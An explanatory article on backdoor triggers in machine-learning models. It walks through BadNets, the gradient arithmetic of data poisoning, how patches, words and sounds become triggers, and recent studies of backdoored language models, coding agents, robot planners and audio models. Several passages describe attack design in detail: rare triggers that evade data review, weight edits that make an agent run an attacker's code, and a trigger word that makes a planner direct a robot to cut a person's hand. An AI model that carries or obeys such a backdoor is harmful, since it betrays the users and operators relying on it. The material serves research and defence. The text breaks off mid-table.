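# Backdoor triggers: why models learn to obey a patch, a keyword or a sound

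## What is a backdoor trigger, and how does training plant one?

In machine learning, a backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word, a phrase or a sound. An attacker who can alter part of a model's training data chooses both the trigger and the target output, which is the label or behaviour that should follow it. The model works as its owner expects on inputs without the trigger.

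A backdoor is a weakness that somebody planted in a model. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed very slightly so that the model gets them wrong, exploit weaknesses that a model has even when nobody has tampered with its training.

Modern work on backdoors starts with *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University planted backdoors in image classifiers. Many of the later measurements also come from image classifiers, so the explanation begins with how these classifiers work.

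### Classifiers, loss and gradient descent

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this with a function F that has a very large number of adjustable parameters, most of which are weights. An image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The units that do this are called neurons, and their outputs are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label.

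Training sets the network's weights using labelled inputs and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the label. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If that probability is 0.98, the loss is about 0.02; if it is 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. The training loss is the sum of these numbers over the whole training set. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step, it calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the training loss, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The procedure is the same whether or not the labels are correct.

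### One poisoned example, from alteration to test

An attacker takes a photograph of a stop sign from a training set of traffic signs, pastes a small yellow square onto the sign, and changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The altered photograph is a poisoned example, and the photographs the attacker leaves alone are benign examples.

When the poisoned photograph first comes up in training, the network responds to the red octagon as it does on any stop sign. It may give "stop" a probability of 0.95 and "speed limit" only 0.02. Since the label is "speed limit", the loss is 3.9, far above the loss on a correctly classified benign sign. The next step therefore shifts the weights to make "speed limit" more probable for this picture. Part of the shift weakens the link between octagons and "stop", but benign stop signs soon restore it. Another part links the yellow square to "speed limit",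 and this link persists because almost no benign pictures contain a yellow square to counteract it. After many passes through the data, the network labels plain stop signs correctly but labels stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The attacker can then put a yellow sticker on a stop sign in the street to trigger the error.

Written out, the training loss has two parts:

L = Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(F(T(xⱼ)), t)

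Here ℓ is the loss on a single example, i runs over the benign examples, each with an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ, and j runs over the poisoned ones. T adds the trigger, and t is the target output. Training lowers the whole sum, and only the attacker knows which examples belong to the second part. Because the two parts cover different inputs, a network with enough capacity can make both of them small.

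*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) uses a similar setup for models that process program code. The attacker contributes a small poisoned subset of the training data and controls nothing else, including the architecture and training settings. According to the study, a poisoned program must meet three conditions to get past the people and tools that check training data. It must still compile, it must do what the original program did, and its trigger must be rare in ordinary code, because otherwise benign inputs would set off the backdoor. Triggers in images must likewise be rare in ordinary images.

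Three quantities describe an attack: the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Suppose that an attacker poisons 100 of the 10,000 pictures in a training set. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set, here 1%. The absolute number of poisoned examples also matters, since about 250 poisoned documents have been enough to backdoor language models with training sets of very different sizes. After training, the model correctly labels 1,920 of 2,000 test pictures without the trigger, so its clean accuracy is 96%. The attacker then adds the yellow square to 400 test pictures of stop signs, and the model labels 380 of them "speed limit", so the attack success rate is 95%. This second test excludes real speed-limit signs, because they would count as successes even without a backdoor. A model trained on unpoisoned data might have scored 96.2% on clean accuracy,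 so a customer who measures only that would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack: the poisoned photograph carries a label that is plainly wrong, and a person who looked through the data could spot it. In a clean-label attack every label stays correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, here real speed-limit signs, so that the yellow square and the label "speed limit" keep occurring together. An early example for images is *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), whose title goes on "without label poisoning". Clean-label poisoning is harder for a reviewer to notice. It also gives training a weaker push towards the trigger, because the network can lower its loss on a genuine speed-limit sign by recognising the sign. (Some features that occur naturally in benign data can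 act as triggers in a similar way, with no attacker involved.)

### BadNets

Gu and colleagues were worried about networks trained by someone else. In 2017, training a large image network could take weeks on many processors, so users often sent the job to a cloud provider or downloaded a finished network and adapted it. In their scenario, the user specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights and accepts them if they are accurate enough on a private set of test images. Earlier poisoning attacks tended to fail that check. Gu and colleagues cite one that poisoned 10% of the data and made a network misclassify a whole class 99% of the time, which any validation test would expose.

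The central finding of *BadNets* is that ordinary training on poisoned data can make a single network both classify normal inputs and override its usual answer when the trigger appears. This matters because the malicious trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the classifier. The user has specified the architecture and would see the extra network.

The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a baseline network with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in unaltered images. The single-pixel test covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the baseline, and the attack success rate never fell below 99.91%. A harder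 version shifted every triggered digit up by one, so that a 3 with the bright pixel became a 4. This required the network to recognise the digit and then change its answer. It failed on 0.56% of triggered images, while its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly better than the baseline's 0.50%. Training appeared to have turned some of the first layer's filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image) into detectors that served only to recognise the trigger.

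These were easy conditions for the attack. A bright dot is very conspicuous in a corner that is otherwise always black, and the paper reports success with "only 10%" of the training set poisoned, a large share by later standards. In some runs, the researchers also had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's data cannot do.

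A more realistic test used 8,612 pictures of American street signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and a standard network for finding and labelling objects. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the network label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Sticker | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
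|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages would pass most acceptance tests. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell whichever sticker was used, by twelve points with the bomb, and a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In another version of the attack, any wrong label counted as a success, and accuracy on signs with the yellow square dropped to 1.3%. The network without the backdoor still labelled 82.0% of such signs correctly, so little of the drop came from the sticker covering part of the sign.

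In the sign networks, the researchers found no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger, but they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer, the deepest layer that extracts visual features, that fired only when the sticker was in the picture. Their explanation is that stickers in photographs vary in size and angle, so the network probably builds its detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes.

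The third experiment tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. A user downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. Following a common practice, the user keeps the convolutional layers, which contain the trigger neurons, and retrains only the final layers on benign Swedish pictures. On clean Swedish signs, the adapted network scored 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor had survived in a weakened form. It lowered accuracy on triggered signs by about nine points, but it no longer produced an output chosen by the attacker.

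The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an average drop of 25%, for a strengthened version that multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before the network was handed over. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

### Editing the weights instead of the data

Data poisoning changes the training examples and leaves it to training to find the weights, whereas an attacker who edits weights by hand, such as by multiplying them, changes the finished model and needs no poisoned examples. By late 2026, weight editing could plant a complete backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can add a hidden trigger to a capable agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique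 for AI agents*, the researchers reused neurons that rarely activate and did not need to retrain the model. In one demonstration, a change of date triggered the agent to download and run the attacker's code. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, and Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Both routes differ from ordinary malware because the backdoor exists only in the model's weights. A model file can also contain malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads it, and conventional scanners look for such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen activity whenever the trigger phrase appears.

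### Where practitioners meet the problem in 2026

Gu and colleagues looked at how people obtained models. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, listed 39 models. For 22 of them, they found no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file is unchanged. One model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

Backdoors can now do more harm because a model may act as well as classify. On 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to execute an attacker's code. Developers often fine-tune agents (train them further) on records of the agents' own work. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes attacks through those records and through the web pages from which developers collect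 them.

The poison can also enter much earlier, in the text on which language models first train. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, altered 0.1% of that text and then used entirely benign data to turn the models into command-line agents. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command in roughly 92% of triggered cases. A record of where a checkpoint came from helps people who download it, but a model that learned from poisoned data can still carry a valid signature. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cautions that signatures, checksums and similar records do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

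## How can a patch, a word or a sound act as a trigger?

A neural network works only with numbers, so it has to convert a trigger into numbers that its output layer can use. In image models, small filters do most of this conversion. Text models use embeddings and attention, while many speech models first turn the sound into a spectrogram, which is a kind of picture.

### Patches

Convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers in the early backdoor experiments, detect local patterns with filters, which are small grids of weights. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

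In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, 0 is black and 1 is white. Every pixel is dark grey (0.3) except for a white square three pixels across. The filter is 3 by 3, and all nine weights equal 1. The network subtracts 8 from each of the filter's sums and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Where the filter lies | Sum | Sum minus 8 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the white square | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
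| One pixel to the side | 6.9 | −1.1 | 0 |
| On the grey background | 2.7 | −5.3 | 0 |

The filter fits into the image in 26 × 26 = 676 places, so it produces 676 responses. One of them is 1 and the rest are 0. Max pooling then keeps only the largest response, which is 1 if the image contains the square and 0 if it does not.

The output layer multiplies that number by a separate weight for each class and adds the result to the class's score. Suppose a plain stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit". Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so with only these two classes "stop" gets 0.999. If training on poisoned examples has set the pooled number's weight for "speed limit" to 12, adding the square raises the "speed limit" score from 2 to 14. The octagon still contributes 9 points to "stop", but the probability of "speed limit" rises to 0.993.

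A single filter of this kind would also set off the backdoor when it sees a white wall, because the wall puts nine white pixels under it. A second layer can correct this by responding only to the combination of white pixels in that spot and dark pixels all around them. Real networks have many layers and can build such combinations, as the street-sign networks of Gu and colleagues probably did for stickers.

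The same nine weights slide over the whole image, so the response moves with the patch, and pooling over the whole image then discards its location. Position can still matter because many networks pool over smaller regions. For example, a network might split the 676 responses into four quarters and keep the largest from each, so that the output layer receives four numbers, each with its own weight. If the attacker always pasted the square into the bottom right corner, the trigger only ever set the bottom-right number to 1, and only that number's weight grew. A square in the top left corner sets a different number to 1, but that number's weight didn't grow, so the backdoor doesn't activate. Poisoned examples with the square in varying places would train all four weights.

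Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, cut the picture into tiles and add a code for each tile's location, so they too can tie a trigger to a place. A patch that straddles two tiles also produces different numbers in the model than the same patch inside one tile.

### Words: from token to embedding

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token corresponds to one row of numbers in a large table. The model processes those numbers, called the token's embedding, instead of the text itself. In Gaperon-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, each row holds 4,096 numbers.

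Training changes a row only when its token occurs in the text. The loss on a sentence depends on the rows that the sentence selects. A slight change to any other row leaves that loss exactly as it was, so gradient descent has no reason to move it. Suppose a made-up word stands in 100 poisoned examples and nowhere else. All the updates to its row then come from those 100 examples, and all of them favour the target output, whereas the row for "the" receives pushes from almost every text in the training set. (This is one reason why rare words suit the attacker.)

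Some models, however, use the same table to read tokens and to predict them, so every training step shifts every row a little. The tokenizer may also split a made-up word into several common pieces, whose rows keep changing as the model trains on ordinary text. The signal is then the combination of pieces, which later layers have to put together.

### How attention carries the word to the output

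The model predicts the next token from the numbers at the last position of the text, while the trigger may stand many words earlier. Attention moves information between positions. In each attention head, the last position produces a list of numbers called a query, q, and every position j up to and including the last produces a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The head then delivers a weighted sum of the values to the last position:

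output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the weights aⱼ add up to 1. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and the trigger's key matches the query with a score of 4 while all the others score 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the trigger gets a weight of 54.6 / (54.6 + 19) = 0.74, and each other token gets about 0.014. The head's output is therefore mostly the trigger's value. In a 20-token text without the trigger, every token scores 0 and gets a weight of 0.05, so the head outputs the average of all the values. Later layers called MLPs, which process each position separately, can turn the head's output into a preference for the target output.

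Whether a token activates the backdoor depends mainly on what the token is and much less on its position in the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving the trigger within the prompt had minimal effect on the response. In that study, the trigger made a model answer harmful requests, and the model's internal representations of harmful requests with the trigger came to resemble those of benign requests.

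Measurements of attention partly agree with this picture. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) reported that attention in backdoored models concentrates on the trigger tokens, and only when the text contains them. The effect varied widely between attention heads and was clearest in the top 1%. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) measured attention from the generated text back to the prompt and found that attention patterns became unusually alike when a trigger was present. For a simple word trigger, the 99th percentile of their cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

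*MetaBackdoor* (2026) estimated how much each token contributed to a prediction. When the trigger was the token "cf", most of the contribution came from that token. When the trigger was the input's length, no single word stood out, and the contributions came from tokens around and after the point where the text crossed the length threshold. These estimates show only correlation with the output, so finding its cause requires an experiment that changes something inside the model.

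### Following one trigger through a language model

The most detailed experiments of this sort use Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. Researchers can easily measure the output language, and they don't have to build a dangerous model.

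In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used a method called activation patching. They ran each model on two inputs, one with the real trigger and one with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then copied one component's activations from the first run into the second and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They used 1,000 English passages and ten fake triggers for each language.

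Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Lasnier and colleagues also listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads appeared on both lists, far more than expected by chance. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse components that the model already has for choosing a language. There might not be such components to reuse for a trigger that causes some other behaviour, and the researchers leave that question open.

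In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) then traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The tokeniser splits the trigger's three words into nine tokens. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads move information from these tokens to the last position. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. The signal stays at the last position until the final layer, where the MLP turns it into a preference for French words. This MLP accounted for about 62% of the effect.

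Nearly all of the trigger's effect passes through that one position. The researchers ran the model with common English words in place of the trigger, then copied the activations at that position into the run with the trigger. Doing this at any single layer they chose removed about 95% of the effect. Their usual method, replacing the trigger with random noise, gave even higher figures, but it often made the model write gibberish, so the test with ordinary words is the better guide.

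The trigger depended heavily on the order of the tokens within each word and much less on the order of the words. With all nine tokens shuffled, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 69.8% of the time in the sixth, the complete reversal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

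The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's activations to distinguish French from English. Through much of the second half of the network, the probes labelled triggered text as English, although the model was about to write French. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the signal's path, because ordinary French had no stable direction in those layers. The experiment does establish that the signal was present and that the probes did not detect it.

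Part of the model can also respond to the trigger without influencing the output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At layer 15 of the same model, they found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results). Switching features off had a large effect only in the residual stream, where it cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3% in one run and the share of German ones from 92% to zero in another.

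Adding a feature to prompts without the trigger was a harder test. A French feature in the residual stream produced French 89% of the time, but the equivalent test for German failed. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training text. That can't fully explain the failure, because a feature from another autoencoder, trained without triggered text, produced German 93% of the time.

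Some backdoors rely on fewer heads. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling the learned attention of a single head in a critical layer lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3% in Gaperon, because this test damages a working backdoor, while the Gaperon test repairs a broken one. Still, they suggest that not every backdoor follows the path found in Gaperon.

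### Trigger words that move a robot

Some robots use a large language model to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in such planners. The attacker cannot change the model, which sits on a central server, and can only influence the soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors that the robot places before each request to adapt the model to its job.

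Training adjusts the soft prompt and leaves the trigger word's embedding unchanged. The word comes after the soft prompt in the input, so attention can combine the two. Training continues until this combination leads to the attacker's plan, while ordinary requests still lead to useful ones. In a simulated household, the invented word "herical" produced a plan to cut a person's hand in 100% of tests. The experiments used up to 20 different trigger words in one planner.

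*Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes a test of the attack on a real wheeled robot, which was told to fetch a plastic apple and cut it. When the command ended with the letters "CF", the robot instead went to a model of a human hand and made the cutting motion there. The two letters changed the robot's movements because it carries out whatever plan the language model gives it.

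### Sounds: the spectrogram

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 for each second. Many speech models convert the list into a spectrogram, a grid in which each column stands for a moment, each row for a frequency, and each value for the energy at that frequency. The calculation takes a short window of the recording, measures how strongly it oscillates at each frequency, and moves on:

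S(m, k) = |Σₙ w(n) · x(n + mH) · e^(−2πikn/N)|²

Here x is the recording, N the number of measurements in the window, w a function that fades the window out at its edges, H the step from one window to the next, m the column and k the row. With N = 1,024 and H = 256, each window lasts 64 milliseconds, and one second of sound gives about 60 columns. Models then usually merge the rows into fewer bands that roughly follow human hearing.

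A steady tone of 1,000 hertz completes exactly 64 oscillations in a 64-millisecond window, so it raises the value in row 64 of every column and appears as a horizontal line across the spectrogram. A click lasts for an instant and contains many frequencies, so it appears as a vertical stripe. Hiss appears as a haze over many rows. When an attacker mixes one of these sounds into speech, its pattern stays much the same whoever is speaking, at least where the speech is quiet. Tones above the range of human hearing work in the same way if the recording can hold them. Some audio encoders skip the spectrogram and learn their own filters for the raw recording, but they can also respond to a repeated pattern.

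A spectrogram is a grid of numbers, like an image, so the patch used in image attacks can also work on audio. In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a small pixel pattern, among other triggers, on models that recognise single spoken commands. With 300 to 350 poisoned clips, the pattern reached attack success rates of about 96–97% on the first version of a standard dataset of such commands.

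One attack used a change in speech rhythm as its trigger. It slowed speech down by duplicating columns of the spectrogram and sped it up by merging neighbouring ones. A neural network called a vocoder turned the altered spectrogram back into sound, and silence filled the clip up to its original length. The words and the voice stayed the same. With 150 to 300 poisoned clips, the rhythm trigger succeeded in more than 99% of tests on spoken commands and 97–99.9% of tests on recognising emotion.

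This pattern has no fixed place in the spectrogram, unlike a tone or a patch. But when every column appears twice, neighbouring columns resemble each other throughout the clip, and a small filter that compares them can detect this anywhere. Every poisoned clip had also passed through the vocoder, so the models may have learned the traces it left as well as the rhythm.

### Everyday sounds and the Whisper model

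Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, writes out whole sentences, whereas a command classifier picks one label from a short list, so an attacker can make a sound trigger a whole phrase. Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, tested this on the smallest version of Whisper, which has 39 million parameters, in an imagined factory with a voice-controlled vehicle.

Seven volunteers each recorded 100 instructions. The researchers divided the 700 recordings into training and test sets and added copies of the training recordings with background noise. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm with either two or three beeps. The researchers made each poisoned example by joining one of these sounds to a recorded instruction and adding a target phrase, such as "reboot" or "move forward and stop", to the transcript. They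 trained five models for each of the 100 combinations of five triggers, five phrases and four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, sounds placed before or after speech reached an average attack success rate of about 90%. Poisoning changed the share of wrongly transcribed words in ordinary speech by less than half a percentage point. In effect, Whisper had learned to transcribe a car horn as though it were a spoken phrase. The exception was the sound of a hydraulic lift, which barely reached 60% when played on its own, perhaps because its steady noise resembled the industrial background in the benign recordings, for which the correct transcript was empty.

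### Audio language models

Newer systems connect an audio encoder to a language model so that a user can ask questions about a recording. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested which component of such a system carries a trigger. The system had an audio encoder, a language model, and a connector that translates between them. The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, about as loud as the speech. The researchers trained some components on poisoned data and froze the others in a clean state.

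| Components that learned from poisoned data | Attack success rate, transcription | Attack success rate, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Audio encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |

The encoder matters most because it determines which properties of the sound reach the rest of the system. In a clean system, adding the click hardly changed the encoder's output. After poisoning for the transcription attack, the cosine similarity between the outputs with and without the click fell from nearly 1 to 0.62. Training had made the encoder pass on the click, which had always been audible. If the encoder's output hardly changes when the click is added, a language model has little to learn from, though the 57.1% for emotion suggests that some trace of the click still gets through.

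One click was enough to change the label for emotion, age or gender, and repeating it lowered the attack success rate for emotion by about 10%. For transcription, Fortier and colleagues had to repeat the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds because they wanted one fixed sentence to replace the entire transcript, and a single click affects only the part of the recording around it. One sound was enough in the Whisper attack because it only had to insert a phrase.

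In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of trigger on three audio language models. The models were trained to refuse harmful spoken requests unless the trigger was present. With triggers in 5% of the training data, changes in speaking speed and emotional tone worked every time on the main test, and background noise worked in 88.7% of cases. Accent changes worked in 51.1% of cases on average, and volume changes in only 4.9%.

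Lin and colleagues conclude that current audio encoders respond little to volume, which would make sense for models that have to understand people both near to and far from a microphone. Accent worked even less well as a trigger than its figures suggest. On one of the other test sets, the models answered 53% of harmful requests in the trigger accent, but they also answered about 45% of those without it. The poisoning had mostly weakened refusals on that test set, and the accent added little.

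### What patches, words and sounds have in common

All these triggers have roughly the same effect on h(x), the numbers that reach the output layer for an input x. Adding the trigger changes them to approximately h(x) + v, where v is about the same for every input. If w is the set of weights connecting these numbers to the target output, the target's score rises by w·v. In the white-square example, v was the pooled response of 1 and w was 12, so the score rose by 12, more than enough to close the gap of 7 between the two classes.

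A good trigger is constant, so the same adjustment of w lowers the loss on every poisoned example. It is also easy for the network to detect, meaning v is large enough to stand out from the variation between ordinary inputs. The sound of the hydraulic lift alone was too similar to the background, and a change in volume was mostly lost in the encoder. A good trigger is also nearly independent of the rest of the input. The network can learn that a yellow square means "speed limit" without learning a separate rule for each sign, angle and kind of weather, because the square goes with the same label in all of them.

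The constant part need not be visible in the raw input. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a person's natural voice as the trigger, so no two triggered recordings had the same words or the same sound wave. Speech recognisers learn to give the same transcript whoever is talking, which tends to suppress the information this attack needs. The researchers, who controlled the training as well as the data, first trained the models to tell speakers apart and then tied one speaker to the target output. On new recordings of that speaker, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with a medium-sized Whisper and 97.0% with Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia. Other voices set it off in 1.7% of cases for Whisper and in none for Parakeet. The training also made Whisper transcribe less accurately, raising its word error rate on one set of ordinary recordings from 6.7% to 13.2%.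 Without the first stage, the models could still learn to produce a fixed phrase, but they were less reliable at producing it only for the right voice.

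## Why do the benign examples not cancel the poisoned ones?

A benign example works against a backdoor only if it contains the trigger or something like it, and almost none do. In a simple model, the rest have no effect on the weight that links the trigger to the target output.

### The gradient on the trigger's weight

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show this. Suppose it has to decide whether a picture shows a speed-limit sign (y = 1) or some other sign (y = 0). It calculates a score z and converts the score into a probability p:

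z = b + w·x + ut, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x holds the ordinary features of the picture, such as shape and colour, w holds their weights, and b is a constant. The trigger feature t is 1 if the picture contains the yellow square and 0 if it doesn't, and u is the trigger's weight. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. A slight rise in the score changes that loss at the rate p − y, and a slight rise in u changes the score at the rate t. Averaged over N examples, the gradient on u is therefore

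∂L/∂u = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) tᵢ

When a picture doesn't contain the square, t is 0, so the whole term is 0 regardless of the picture's label or how badly the model classifies it.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are stop signs with the yellow square and the label "speed limit". At first the model gives them p = 0.02, as it does for any stop sign. Each poisoned example contributes 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, for a total of −98, and the 9,900 benign examples contribute 9,900 × 0 = 0. The gradient is −98 / 10,000 = −0.0098. Gradient descent moves a weight against its gradient, so u rises.

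The push on u is small, but nothing reverses it. A probability of 0.02 corresponds to a score of −3.89, so u has to reach 3.89 before the square makes "speed limit" the more likely answer, and 7.78 before p reaches 0.98. With a step size of 1 and all other weights fixed, u takes about 490 steps to reach 3.89 and about 5,700 to reach 7.78. Doubling the training set with more benign pictures would halve the average push and so double the number of steps, but u would still reach both values.

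Benign examples counteract the poisoned ones on the features they share. Suppose the training set also has 2,000 plain stop signs. Without a trigger feature, a model could not distinguish the 100 poisoned signs from the plain ones, so it would give all of them a probability of about 100 / 2,100 = 4.8% for the attacker's label, and the backdoor would fail. With a trigger feature, the model can keep the octagon's weight where the plain signs need it and use the trigger's weight, u, to raise the probability for the poisoned signs.

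### What if benign examples contain the cue?

If we add 300 correctly labelled benign stop signs with yellow notes stuck on them, the square appears in 400 examples, only 25% of which are labelled "speed limit". If the model has no other way to tell the 400 apart, the sum in the gradient becomes 400p − 100. At p = 0.02 this is −92, so u still rises at first. It stops at 2.79, when p reaches 0.25 and the −75 from the poisoned examples cancels the +75 from the benign ones. The model still labels every triggered stop sign "stop", and further training doesn't change that. The attacker would need more than 300 poisoned examples for the square to make "speed limit" the likelier label.

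The same arithmetic applies to any classifier that fits its training distribution perfectly. Near an input x, its probability for the target output is

[(1 − ρ) f(x) m(x) + ρ g(x)] / [(1 − ρ) f(x) + ρ g(x)]

where ρ is the poisoning rate, f(x) and g(x) are the densities of benign and poisoned inputs near x, and m(x) is the share of those benign inputs that have the target label. With 300 benign inputs, none of them with the target label, and 100 poisoned ones, the result is 25% again. Where f(x) is close to zero, the result is close to 1 even if ρ is tiny. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) analyses a mixture of this kind and concludes that triggered inputs dominate most easily where benign data are sparse.

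In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) studied triggers that shift every input by the same amount. Among triggers of equal size, the best for the attacker shifts inputs in the direction in which the density of benign data falls fastest. If the benign data have no spread in some direction, like points on a flat sheet of paper, even a tiny shift in that direction can be enough for the attack to succeed. The paper defines success by how fast errors shrink as the training set grows, ignoring constant factors, so the result does not establish how many poisoned examples a particular dataset would need.

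### Shared weights

Logistic regression is given the trigger feature t, which has its own weight. A deep network has to learn its own trigger detector, often using weights that also serve other purposes. Benign examples produce a nonzero gradient on these shared weights, so benign training can disturb the trigger's path through the network. For example, Lasnier and colleagues found that some of the attention heads most important to Gaperon's language triggers are also used in the model's normal choice of language. Training on ordinary French text therefore probably changes some of the weights the triggers depend on.

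The derivation still holds for parts of a network that respond only to the trigger. When a neuron's activation function sets its output to zero, its gradient is also zero. The white-square filter outputs zero on images without the square, so those images do not change its weights. The street-sign networks of Gu and colleagues contained groups of neurons that fired only for the sticker.

Other parts of the network may behave in roughly the same way. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, studied 14 attacks and 12 defences and identified orthogonality as a key characteristic of backdoors. Orthogonality means that the gradients of the benign task and the backdoor are at right angles, so a small step that lowers the benign loss barely changes the backdoor's loss. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor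 attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved an exact version for linear models. If the backdoor lies along a direction that benign data never use, it leaves every benign output unchanged.

### Rare words and common words

In text, the frequency of a word in benign data has the same role as the 300 yellow notes. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) counted words in UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and found "the" in 99.5% of conversations and "is" in 95.8%. A model that learned to give the target output after "the" would be wrong on nearly all of its benign training data. An invented word doesn't appear in the benign data, so no benign example contradicts the link between that word and the target output.

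*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tested this on film reviews. The researchers inserted a sentence calling an actor "strong", or a synonym, into 5% of the training reviews and labelled those reviews negative. They measured how often the same sentence made the model classify a positive test review as negative.

| Trigger word | Occurrences in benign reviews | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | LSTM | BERT and RoBERTa |
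|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 1,681 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
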